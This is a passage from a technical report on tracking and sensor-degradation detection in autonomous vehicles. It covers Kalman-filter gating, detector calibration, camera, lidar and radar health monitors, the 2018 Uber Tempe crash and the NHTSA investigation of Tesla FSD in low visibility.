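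The filter recovers slowly. If all later measurements are correct and the track's position error stays the same, the gate rejects the first seven before P grows large enough for it to accept the eighth. At ten frames a second, a tracker that deletes confirmed tracks after more than half a second without a detection would delete this one before then. The rejected measurements would meanwhile start a new track, but the tracker would not report it until it had enough detections. For about half a second, the only confirmed track of the pedestrian would be 2.4 metres from the correct position.

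The outcome is worse if the detector repeats the error. The second wrong measurement is only 0.1 metres from the displaced track, so it and every later one fit the track almost perfectly. The track then looks reliable although its position is wrong.

A settled track is better protected against a single large error. With P = 0.09 m², as in the first pedestrian example, and R = 0.04 m², the gate extends only 0.93 metres to either side and would reject the wrong measurement. New tracks and tracks that have just gone several frames without a detection are most vulnerable.

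A large R also causes problems. With R = 4 m², the gate extends 5.8 metres to either side instead of 2.6, so it may admit a detection of another person. If the tracker used this value for every measurement, it would eventually move the track only 15% of the way towards each one, compared with 77% for R = 0.04 m², and the track would be slow to reflect that the pedestrian had stopped. R should therefore rise only when a measurement is poor, and by enough to make a difference. Preventing the error in this example took a hundredfold increase, but the factor α used by Meng and colleagues always lies between 0.6 and 2.7. Applying it here would leave the displacement between 2.25 and 2.44 metres, whatever the confidence.

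### A false object

Confident wrong detections can also lead a tracker to assign a high existence probability to an object that doesn't exist. Suppose the tracker starts with an existence probability of 0.1 and receives three detections in successive frames. Each detection multiplies the odds that the object exists by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detection is if the object exists than if it doesn't.

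The tracker assumes a ratio of 18. Under Küppers's rule, this corresponds to a confidence of 0.96 from a detector whose detections are correct 60% of the time on average. The starting odds are 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and three detections raise them to (0.1 / 0.9) × 18³ = 648.

On unfamiliar inputs, however, the detector may be almost as likely to produce such confident detections when there is no object as when there is one. If only 69% of them are correct, the ratio should be 1.5.

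| Likelihood ratios of the three detections | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 18, 18 (assumed by the tracker) | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 (unfamiliar input, independent errors) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1.5, 1, 1 (unfamiliar input, repeated error) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last row applies when the second and third detections only repeat the first. A bike rack that looks like a pedestrian in one lidar scan will probably look like one a tenth of a second later, whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the later detections add no evidence and their ratio is 1. In Küppers's experiments, the tracker output a track when the track's existence probability exceeded 0.5. By that rule, it would have reported this false object after the first detection, and by the third it would have assigned the object an existence probability close to 1.

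Recalibration can replace the ratio of 18 with a more accurate one if the calibration data include similar inputs, but it does not remove the dependence between frames. Küppers's filter assumes that, once the object's current state is known, earlier detections give no further information about the current detection. A lasting cause of error, such as a stain on the lens, violates this assumption.

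The definition of "existence" also poses a problem. Because Küppers counts a detection with the wrong class as an error, a well-calibrated tracker should assign a low existence probability to a kangaroo reported as a cyclist, even though the obstacle is real. A tracker that must handle unfamiliar objects needs one probability that something is there and separate probabilities for what it is. An OOD flag that casts doubt only on the class should then not change the probability that something is there.

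### Predicting the measurement variance

To get a realistic R for each detection, Lee and Waslander modified YOLOX, a fast camera detector, so that it predicts a variance for each box coordinate as well as the box itself. They treat these variances as ellipses around the top-left and bottom-right corners, each meant to contain the true corner 95% of the time. They then added four extensions to existing trackers:

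1. The Kalman filter uses the predicted variances as R.
2. A filter discards a detection if an ellipse is too large relative to its box. On driving video, the limit is 65% of the box's width or height at first and 30% in a later check.
3. The tracker enlarges unmatched boxes to the outer edges of their ellipses and tries again to match them with tracks.
4. In this last round, the most certain detections choose first.

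They tested the extensions on BDD100K driving video. Their main measure was multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false objects and identity switches) to true objects. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a new identity to an object it was already following. The table shows how each extension changed ByteTrack's results, with MOTA averaged over the object classes.

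| Extensions | MOTA | Change in identity switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | |
| Predicted R only | 32.4% | −0.6% |
| Filter only | 32.6% | −4.1% |
| Filter and enlarged boxes | 34.8% | −14.3% |
| Filter, enlarged boxes and order of choice | 34.9% | −14.3% |
| All four | 35.1% | −19.4% |

The predicted R had almost no effect by itself but helped somewhat in combination with the others. Most of the gain came from enlarging the boxes to account for position uncertainty when assigning detections to tracks. Lee and Waslander suspect that the true errors are not normally distributed, which would fit Küppers's finding about heavy tails.

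With all four extensions, ByteTrack missed about 6% fewer objects but reported 24% more false ones. OC-SORT, another tracker, reported fewer false objects but missed more, and it made 19% fewer identity switches. Both trackers performed poorly before the extensions because neither compared the appearance of objects. On a separate test set, the extended ByteTrack made 73,124 identity switches, while the best published tracker in the comparison made 13,626.

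The predicted variances were too small on driving video. Lee and Waslander evaluated them by negative log-likelihood, which is high when the predicted distribution gives the true box little probability. It was 640 on BDD100K, a driving dataset, and 12.6 on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, although the distributions were about equally narrow on both. The detector's position errors were larger than its variances implied, even on the kind of data it had been trained on. Küppers's detector predicted variances that were too large on driving images from the same collection, so an engineer can't assume in advance whether predicted variances will be too small or too large.

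The effect of the extensions also depends on the detector. With BayesOD, a less accurate detector that predicted much wider distributions, extending ByteTrack lowered its MOTA on driving video from 16.6% to 12.1% and more than tripled its false objects. Extending OC-SORT raised its MOTA from −11.5% to 5.3%. (MOTA is negative when errors outnumber true objects.) Detectors are likely to be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so the ByteTrack result is a reason for caution, although BayesOD's low accuracy was on familiar inputs.

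### Measuring the measurement variance

The method by Solano-Carrillo and colleagues, which measures the spread of a detector's overlapping candidate boxes, needs no retraining. Adding it to BoT-SORT, a tracker that compensates for camera motion, raised HOTA from 53.8 to 55.8 on DanceTrack, a collection of videos of similarly dressed dancers who often cross paths. HOTA balances finding objects against keeping their identities. MOTA, which is based on the total number of errors, stayed at 89.7, so the gain came from following the dancers better, not from making fewer of those errors. Speed fell from about 32 to 27 frames a second.

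On MOT20, whose videos show 62 to 246 pedestrians per frame, the original tracker tended to do better. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the measured spread becomes inaccurate when so many people block one another from view. This is plausible, since candidate boxes for one person may overlap with those for a neighbor.

The method has a more basic limitation for confident wrong detections, because the candidate boxes all come from one network processing one image. If they cluster in the wrong place, their spread is small, and so is R. The candidates around a pedestrian printed on a billboard, for example, may cluster very tightly. The spread reveals a blurred or partly hidden edge much better than an unfamiliar object.

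### Calibration in tracking

Küppers compared the effects of calibrating class confidence and position uncertainty in one tracker. He used 200 BDD100K sequences of about 200 frames each, fitting the corrections on half and testing on the rest.

Calibrating the confidences had the larger effect. With the position-dependent histogram binning described earlier, MOTA rose from 36.8% to 47.4%, and identity switches fell from 2.23 to 1.64 per object. Most of this gain came from fewer false tracks, but the tracker became worse at following real objects. The share of objects it followed for more than 80% of their time in view fell from 38% to 27%, and the share it followed for less than 20% rose from 18% to 24%.

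Part of the change may come from keeping the output threshold at 0.5. The original detector was overconfident, so calibration lowers many existence probabilities, and fewer tracks pass the threshold. Raising the threshold without calibration might have produced some of the same gain.

The simplest position correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor:

w = √(average of (error / predicted standard deviation)²)

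If errors are typically twice as large as predicted, the factor w is 2. Applying it raised MOTA only from 36.8% to 37.6%. A more flexible version, in which the factor depends on the predicted box and its variances, reached 37.7%.

Better-calibrated positions did not always improve tracking. One variant also estimated correlations between the errors in a box's position and size. Its predicted ranges contained the true box at the rate closest to the stated one, but MOTA fell to 34.9% and identity switches rose. Küppers suggests that its narrower ranges left fewer detections inside the gate. He recommends adjusting the filter's process noise together with R, since both determine the gate.

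None of these experiments tested a tracker on out-of-distribution objects or degraded sensors. Lee and Waslander give snow, night and occlusion as reasons for their work, and BDD100K contains varied weather, but they trained and tested on the same collections, as did Küppers. Meng and colleagues used MOT17 and MOT20, two standard sets of pedestrian videos. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues came closest to testing on changed data. They swapped two randomly chosen pixels in every frame and repeated each experiment up to 20 times. This shows whether a result is stable under tiny disturbances, but a fogged lens would change far more of the image.

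The results show that uncertainty estimates can improve tracking of familiar objects, with mixed effects on misses and false positives. They don't show that R will rise when the input is unfamiliar, as the pedestrian example required. A test could withhold a class from training, as Kösel and colleagues did for lidar detection, then measure the position error of that class's tracks and how long false tracks last.

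### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system's changing classifications affected its use of tracking history.

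The car combined lidar, radar and cameras, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

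| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
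| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The positions alone would have shown that she was moving. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 1.4 metres sideways between the 5.2- and 4.2-second marks, a distance lidar can easily measure. The system continued to detect her, but each time it assigned her a new class, it predicted her path as if she had just appeared.

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the system wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane, even though the class had stayed the same long enough for it to use some history. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system might therefore have mispredicted her path even if it had consistently classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

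When the system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

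It is unclear whether the crash involved an OOD input in the sense used here, because the NTSB's timeline lists classes without confidences, and a person pushing a bicycle can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. The crash still shows that a wrong class can harm a tracking system even when its position measurements are good. It is also a reason not to respond to an OOD flag by deleting a track or restarting it under a new class, since the motion history may be the most reliable information the system has about an unfamiliar object.

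After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Because the simulated system recognised her as a pedestrian early, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough if her class had kept changing.

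## Detecting a degraded or corrupted sensor

A tracker can limit the effect of a bad measurement by giving it a larger variance R. But the detector's confidence may stay high when the measurement is bad, so the tracker needs another warning. A sensor-health monitor can provide one by checking the sensor's data, and sometimes its electronics, for signs of dirt, weather or a fault.

Three questions about a suspect sensor are easy to confuse: whether its signal is abnormal, whether this will make perception worse, and whether there is still time to respond. A dead pixel is abnormal but rarely affects detection. A raindrop on the lens may cover only sky in one frame and a pedestrian a second later. A monitor may detect that low sun has blinded the camera only 20 metres before a stopped car, which at 30 metres a second leaves two-thirds of a second to respond.

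Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes of bad camera, lidar and radar data into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. (Exteroceptive sensors observe the surroundings rather than the vehicle itself.) They found that most vision studies concern weather and raindrops, and that comparatively few studies cover radar faults. Most diagnostic models were also trained on data dominated by bad weather, so their results may not apply to a failing amplifier or a software error.

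### Image quality and dirt on the lens

The simplest camera checks measure brightness, contrast and sharpness. Fog lowers contrast and a fogged lens blurs edges, but a plain concrete wall also has little contrast and few edges. More elaborate image-quality measures, such as BRISQUE and NIQE, compare an image's statistics with those expected of undistorted images.

A single quality number for the whole frame can miss local damage. The pedestrian from the first example fills a box of 30 by 85 pixels, or about 0.12% of a high-definition frame. A splash of mud that size could hide her completely but barely change the frame's average sharpness.

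A segmentation network can detect dirt on a camera by labelling each pixel or small tile as clean, partly obscured or blocked. It learns from images in which people have outlined the dirt, or from clean images with artificial dirt added. Comparing successive frames also helps, because dirt stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. The tracker can use the resulting map to avoid treating a missing detection in a blocked area as evidence that no object is there, but the map can't recover what the dirt hides.

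### A health score for cameras

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to assess a camera from a single image. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) It estimates the severity s, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, glare, motion blur and lens occlusion. It also produces a map of unreliable regions and combines the severities into a health index:

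H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

An index of at least 0.9 counts as healthy and one below 0.6 as critical. Lens occlusion has the largest weight w, 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives an index of 0.7^1.84 = 0.52. Vignetting, a darkening towards the corners, has a weight of 0.77, so the same severity gives 0.76. Subtracting the average of the twelve severities from 1 would give 0.975 in both cases, so the occluded lens would count as healthy. But the weights, and so the reliability of the index, depend on Aher's judgement of how dangerous each degradation is.

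Aher added artificial degradations to KITTI driving images, so the exact severities were known for training. The test raised severity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A warning counted as early if the index fell below 0.8 before YOLOv8, a standard camera detector, had lost 20% of its accuracy.

| Warning signal | Correlation with detector accuracy | Average lead, in severity units |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.59 | No early warning |
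| NIQE | 0.73 | No early warning |
| PIQE, a similar quality measure | 0.72 | No early warning |
| Detector's average confidence | 0.90 | No early warning |
| Feature distance from clean images | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Health index | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The detector's confidence followed its accuracy closely but fell too late to give a warning. Feature distance, an OOD score of the kind described earlier, gave some warning without being trained on any degraded images. The health index gave more warning, but it was trained on the same twelve degradations used in the test, so the comparison favours it.

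The lead times also need some care. The detector lost 20% of its accuracy under only seven of the twelve degradations, yet the monitor issued a warning for all twelve. Even the strongest defocus blur, glare and sensor noise in the test left the detector above the failure threshold. Those five warnings correctly reported an abnormal signal, but they didn't predict worse detection by this detector. (They might still matter for another task, such as reading signs.)

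Compression had the longest lead, 0.90, so the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less. By Aher's formula, the true index at 0.1 is 0.92, which counts as healthy. The monitor must therefore have underestimated the index, and this error increased its measured lead. Without compression, the average lead falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

The warning time from a given lead in severity depends on how fast the degradation develops. A lead of 0.5 gives about five minutes if fog takes ten minutes to reach full severity, but no usable warning if mud covers the lens between two frames.

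The monitor recognised the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow, none of them used for training, with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each category, so a common category can't dominate. This result is encouraging for a network trained on artificial weather. But the photographs come from DAWN, a collection of bad-weather scenes, so the result doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a clear day.

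### Classifying camera faults

*VALISENS* (2025), a project that combines sensors on vehicles and at the roadside, first aged automotive cameras by repeatedly heating and cooling them. This caused no significant gradual loss of sharpness, so the project concentrated on faults with an immediate effect, such as dirt, ice, fogging and permanent defects in the image sensor. It trained four classifiers to recognise these faults and bad weather in raw camera images.

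The best network had an F1 score of 0.981, averaged over the classes. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of faults that the classifier flags. The researchers chose a network that scored 0.978 because it worked better on unseen datasets. That choice was sensible because their training images came from laboratory recordings, several public datasets and faults they created themselves. A classifier trained on such a mix can score well partly by recognising which collection an image comes from, as in the OOD tests that mixed driving images with ordinary photographs.

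As with unfamiliar objects, most flags will be false if faults are rare. If one frame in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 98% of faulty frames but wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, only about one in 21 of its flags is correct.

In a separate road test, the researchers measured how lens faults affected an object detector. Its mean average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with one partly covered by a leaf. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 samples, but the drop for the covered lens is large. The researchers didn't publish the fault classifier's results on these images, which would have shown whether its abnormal signal coincided with worse detection.

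### Missing and weak lidar echoes

A lidar monitor can start by counting echoes from beams that should hit something. This is more informative than the total number of points, because an open field returns fewer echoes than a street between buildings. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above flat ground, a beam pointing 5° downwards reaches the road after about 21 metres. When every downward beam in one sector returns nothing, open sky can't be the cause, so this check would catch many cases of the dead sector described earlier. However, a wet road can produce a similar gap by reflecting the laser away from the sensor.

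Echo intensity helps to find subtler faults. A failing laser or a dirty cover weakens echoes from ordinary road surface, and a monitor can detect this by comparing them with the usual strength at the same distance. A slow decline over weeks suggests ageing or dirt, while a sudden one may just mean rain has started.

Fog produces a more distinctive pattern. The share of light that survives a distance r is exp(−βr), where β describes the fog's density. Aher used this law to simulate fog in camera images. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the surviving share is exp(−2βr). If visibility is 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre. Light from an object 20 metres away then reaches the camera at 30% of its original strength, but the lidar echo falls to 9% of its strength in clear air. Distant echoes disappear first, while droplets near the sensor add weak echoes.

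A network can also learn what ordinary scans look like and give each new scan an anomaly score, for example by measuring how poorly it reconstructs the scan from a compressed version. This may catch faults that nobody anticipated. It may also flag a healthy lidar the first time its vehicle crosses a long bridge, because the score depends on both the scene and the sensor.

Possenti and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that sorts camera and lidar faults into predefined types, using radar as a fault-free reference. Comparing the lidar with the radar makes it easier to tell a faulty lidar from an unusual scene, provided the radar has no faults itself.

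### Radar noise and blockage

A radar receiver produces a roughly constant level of noise even when there is nothing to detect. A monitor can measure this noise floor in parts of the signal that contain no echoes. A rise suggests interference, perhaps from another car's radar, and a fall suggests the receiver has lost amplification. Possenti and colleagues cite a study that modelled amplifier loss and failed antenna elements in an airborne radar, so these faults also matter outside road vehicles.

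To detect mud or wet snow on the radar's cover, a blockage check looks for weaker echoes, fewer detections and unusually strong reflections at very short range. The noise floor does not reveal the blockage, because most of the noise arises in the receiver behind the cover. If a layer lets through half the power in each direction, the echo has a quarter of its normal power. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum detection range shrinks to (1/4)^(1/4) = 0.71 of its normal value, for example from 150 to 106 metres. The radar still reports nearby cars normally but misses distant ones.

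However, a lack of distant echoes is weak evidence that a radar is blocked. On an empty desert road, a working radar may detect almost nothing for minutes, so a check that counts detections would raise a false alarm. A check that waits for more evidence may miss a real blockage for just as long.

Radar can also check its own alignment. If the car travels at speed v, a stationary object at an angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at v × cos θ. At 30 metres a second, a guardrail post at 30° approaches at 26.0 metres a second. If the radar has turned by 1° in its mounting and places the post at 31°, the expected speed for that angle is 25.7 metres a second. The difference is small, but it recurs for hundreds of posts. An error of 1° would shift the measured position of a car 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, enough to put it near the edge of its lane.

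### Late and frozen data

Some faults are not visible in any single image or scan. If a camera frame's timestamp is wrong by 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second will misplace stationary objects by 3 metres, more than twice the 1.29 metres that the pedestrian's gate allowed. Monitors for any sensor can check that timestamps increase at the expected rate, that frame numbers have no gaps, and that data arrive in time to be used.

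These checks miss a software error that repeatedly sends the last frame with a new timestamp. The tracker then receives confident detections of a scene that no longer exists. Real sensors are noisy, so two camera images or lidar scans should almost never match exactly, even when the car is stationary. Comparing successive frames can therefore reveal a freeze within two or three frames. Heavy compression or a completely dark scene can also produce identical images, which is a reason not to react to the first match.

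Aher's monitor examines one image at a time, so it cannot detect a frozen camera. The twelve degradations it covers also exclude dead pixels, wipers and lens misalignment. Aher suggests that using several frames could help distinguish lasting dirt from a brief obstruction.

### What corruption benchmarks measure

Researchers often test perception on deliberately corrupted data. Most of these benchmarks measure how much accuracy a perception network loses, not whether a monitor detects the corruption. A network that stays fully accurate despite a dirty lens would get the best possible robustness score without ever reporting the dirt. A monitor could also detect every dirty image while the network failed on all of them.

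*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur, soiling and scratches to the nuScenes camera images. For dirt, it divides each image into a 10-by-10 grid, places patches at random within the cells, and makes the patches more prominent in bright areas. It provides three levels of severity to test how robust perception is. Researchers could also use the images to test fault detection, since every corrupted image has a clean counterpart.

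The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues comes closer to testing detection. It can corrupt data in 94 ways (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. It can also insert a fault for a continuous run of frames and label each frame with the fault's category and severity, so researchers could use it to measure how many frames a monitor needs to detect a fault. So far, Possenti and colleagues have published examples of corrupted data but no detection rates.

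| Test | Sensors | Result it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Camera | Lost accuracy |
| Robo3D | Lidar | Lost accuracy |
| 27 corruptions by Dong and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Lost accuracy |
| *Occluded nuScenes* | Camera | Lost accuracy |
| *VALISENS* fault classifier | Camera | Detected corruption |
| *VALISENS* road test | Camera | Lost accuracy |
| Aher's severity test | Camera | Both |
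| Toolkit by Possenti and colleagues | Camera, lidar and radar | Neither yet, but its labels allow tests of detection |

A monitor trained on artificial corruptions may learn to recognise the editing, as may one trained on lidar scans with inserted objects. Aher acknowledges that real driving can combine a dirty windscreen, road spray, reflections and motion blur in ways that the artificial images don't reproduce.

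### The cost of waiting for more frames

A monitor that reacts to every suspicious frame raises too many false alarms, so designers usually require several in a row. At 10 frames a second, requiring ten delays detection by at least one second, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 30 metres.

The delay can be much longer if the monitor does not flag every bad frame, because each miss restarts the count. The table assumes that the monitor flags 80% of frames from a faulty sensor and 5% of frames from a healthy one, and that its errors are independent.

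| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms per hour | Average delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 0.13 s | 4 m |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.48 s | 14 m |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 4.2 s | 125 m |

Under these assumptions, requiring ten frames would be a poor choice. Five frames already reduce false alarms to about one in 94 hours, and the other five add more than three seconds to the average delay.

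With a running total, the monitor doesn't have to start again after each miss. For these rates, each flagged frame adds ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.8 to the total, each unflagged frame subtracts 1.6, and the total never falls below zero. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10.5, false alarms occur at most about once an hour on average, and the monitor detects a fault after about six frames, or 18 metres.

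A long tunnel or a stretch of spray can produce dozens of false flags in a row, so the actual number of false alarms would be higher than in the table. To measure that number, designers need recordings of continuous driving rather than collections of single images.

Detection is only the first part of the response. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second. The monitor takes one second to detect the problem, the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to start braking, and the car then decelerates at 6 m/s². It covers 30 + 45 + 75 = 150 metres before it stops. If the driver can see only 100 metres, even an instant warning would not be enough, because reacting and braking take 120 metres. The car has to slow down before visibility gets that bad.

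Some responses can require less evidence than others. A tracker could raise R for a suspicious region after one or two frames, because an unnecessary increase does little harm if it is brief. Slowing the car or alerting the driver unnecessarily does more harm, so these responses could require more frames.

### UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without requiring the driver to watch the road. It requires the system to detect environmental conditions that reduce its detection range and to compensate for them, for example by preventing activation, handing control back to the driver or reducing speed. The manufacturer describes this strategy, and the approval authority assesses it.

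The system must also check itself for failures and confirm that it still performs as required. The regulation gives the example of checking that the sensors have detected at least one object at or beyond their declared range since the car started. This would reveal that a partly blocked radar has lost range, at least if the blockage was there when the car started.

The requirement on reduced detection range doesn't specify what share of impairments the system must detect, or how quickly. After a failure, the system must ask the driver to take over, and it normally allows at least ten seconds before starting an emergency procedure to stop the car safely. At 30 metres a second, the car can travel 300 metres in that time, relying on whatever its sensors can still detect. Handing over control therefore works better when fog thickens gradually than when mud suddenly covers a camera.

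### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether this software detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

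NHTSA's investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which began in October 2024, lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

By 18 March 2026, the number of incidents had reached nine, with one person killed and one injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where FSD again did not detect the problem or gave an alert too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

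A tracker that treats missing detections in a degraded view as evidence that an object has gone would be expected to lose track of vehicles. However, NHTSA's documents do not describe how FSD's tracking works, so FSD may have lost track of vehicles for a different reason.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, if the cars had already had the update, it might have affected three of the nine incidents, though not necessarily prevented them. This suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six.

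On the same day in March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. According to NHTSA's opening summary, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. In the summary, NHTSA also adds six recent incidents that may be related and raises concerns about both the original and the updated software.

FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports, citing Reuters, that Tesla says FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the company's reliance on cameras in an earlier post, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, arguing that vision had become so good that radar was making the signal noisier. In April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon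 counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminated the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when the degradation detection update had reached customers or which vehicles had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, between detection and the alert to the driver, and between the alert and the system switching itself off. These figures would help show whether drivers had time to respond. NHTSA also asked for the numbers of correct and false detections, and any change in missed detections after Tesla tried to reduce false braking.

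In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less intrusive warning makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but a distracted driver may be slower to notice it. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety. It also asked Tesla to explain public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", which are hard to reconcile with the company's position that drivers must be ready to take over.

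Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those about individual crashes and false braking. The deadline for reporting the detection and alert times did not change, but Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way. The article reports that a Tesla struck a parked police car in California on 13 October, and that its driver said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash adds little to the evidence on degradation detection.

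The nine incidents show that drivers can enter poor visibility with FSD engaged and receive no useful warning. They can't show how often this happens, because crash reports leave out the drives that ended safely. Suppose the software warned drivers in time on 9,900 of 10,000 occasions, and all the crashes came from the other 100. A review of only those crashes would find that the warning had failed in every case. It would find the same if the warning had failed on 5,000 occasions.

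The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA believes that limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) notes that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal November 2023 crash seven months later.

NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The agency could then calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged, but comparing FSD with manual driving in fog or glare also requires the mileage in those conditions. Drivers may switch FSD off when visibility gets worse, or use it mainly on roads where crashes are rarer, and either habit would distort a comparison based on total mileage.

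## Checking detections against past tracks and other sensors

An OOD score measures how closely an input resembles the training data. A consistency check compares a detection with other information about the same scene, such as the object's track or another sensor's detections, so a detection can pass one test and fail the other.

| | Agrees with the track and other sensors | Contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
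| Looks familiar | A pedestrian whom camera, lidar and radar all detect | A pedestrian printed on a billboard |
| Looks unfamiliar | A kangaroo that all three sensors detect | Lens flare that the camera reports as a vehicle |

If several sensors keep measuring an unfamiliar object in plausible positions, it is probably real, and the tracker should doubt only its class.

### Averaging the innovations

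The gate tests one measurement at a time, so it misses moderate errors that recur. A monitor can detect some of these by averaging the gate's ratio, the squared innovation divided by S, over several frames. If the filter's model is correct, successive innovations are independent, and the sum of N ratios for a single quantity follows a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom. For ten frames, 99% of sums lie below 23.21, so an average above 2.32 is suspicious.

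The table shows the expected average ratio for four problems when this test is applied to the pedestrian's filter from the first example, ignoring the gate. That filter has a gain of 0.36 and assumes a typical lidar error of 0.4 metres. For the jump, averaging starts at the frame in which the jump occurs.

| Frames averaged | 99% limit | Lasting jump of 1.2 m | Lidar error of 0.8 m | Drift of 2 cm per frame | Steady false object |
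|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

An average over a few frames detects a jump best, because the track soon moves to the new position and the innovations return to normal. Detecting an understated variance takes a longer average. If the lidar's typical error is twice what the filter assumes, most single measurements still pass the gate, but the average over ten frames will usually exceed its limit. A monitor could compute both a short and a long average.

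The average must include measurements that the gate rejected. With the doubled lidar error, the accepted measurements alone would average roughly 1.7, below the ten-frame limit. Including rejected measurements is difficult on a crowded pavement, because they may belong to someone else.

This test can barely detect slow drift. If the measurements drift by 2 centimetres per frame at ten frames a second, the track is almost 2 metres from the true position after ten seconds. But the drift adds only 0.02 / 0.36 = 0.056 metres to each innovation, because the track follows the measurements. A filter that also estimates speed would include the drift in its speed estimate, so the drift would add even less to each innovation.

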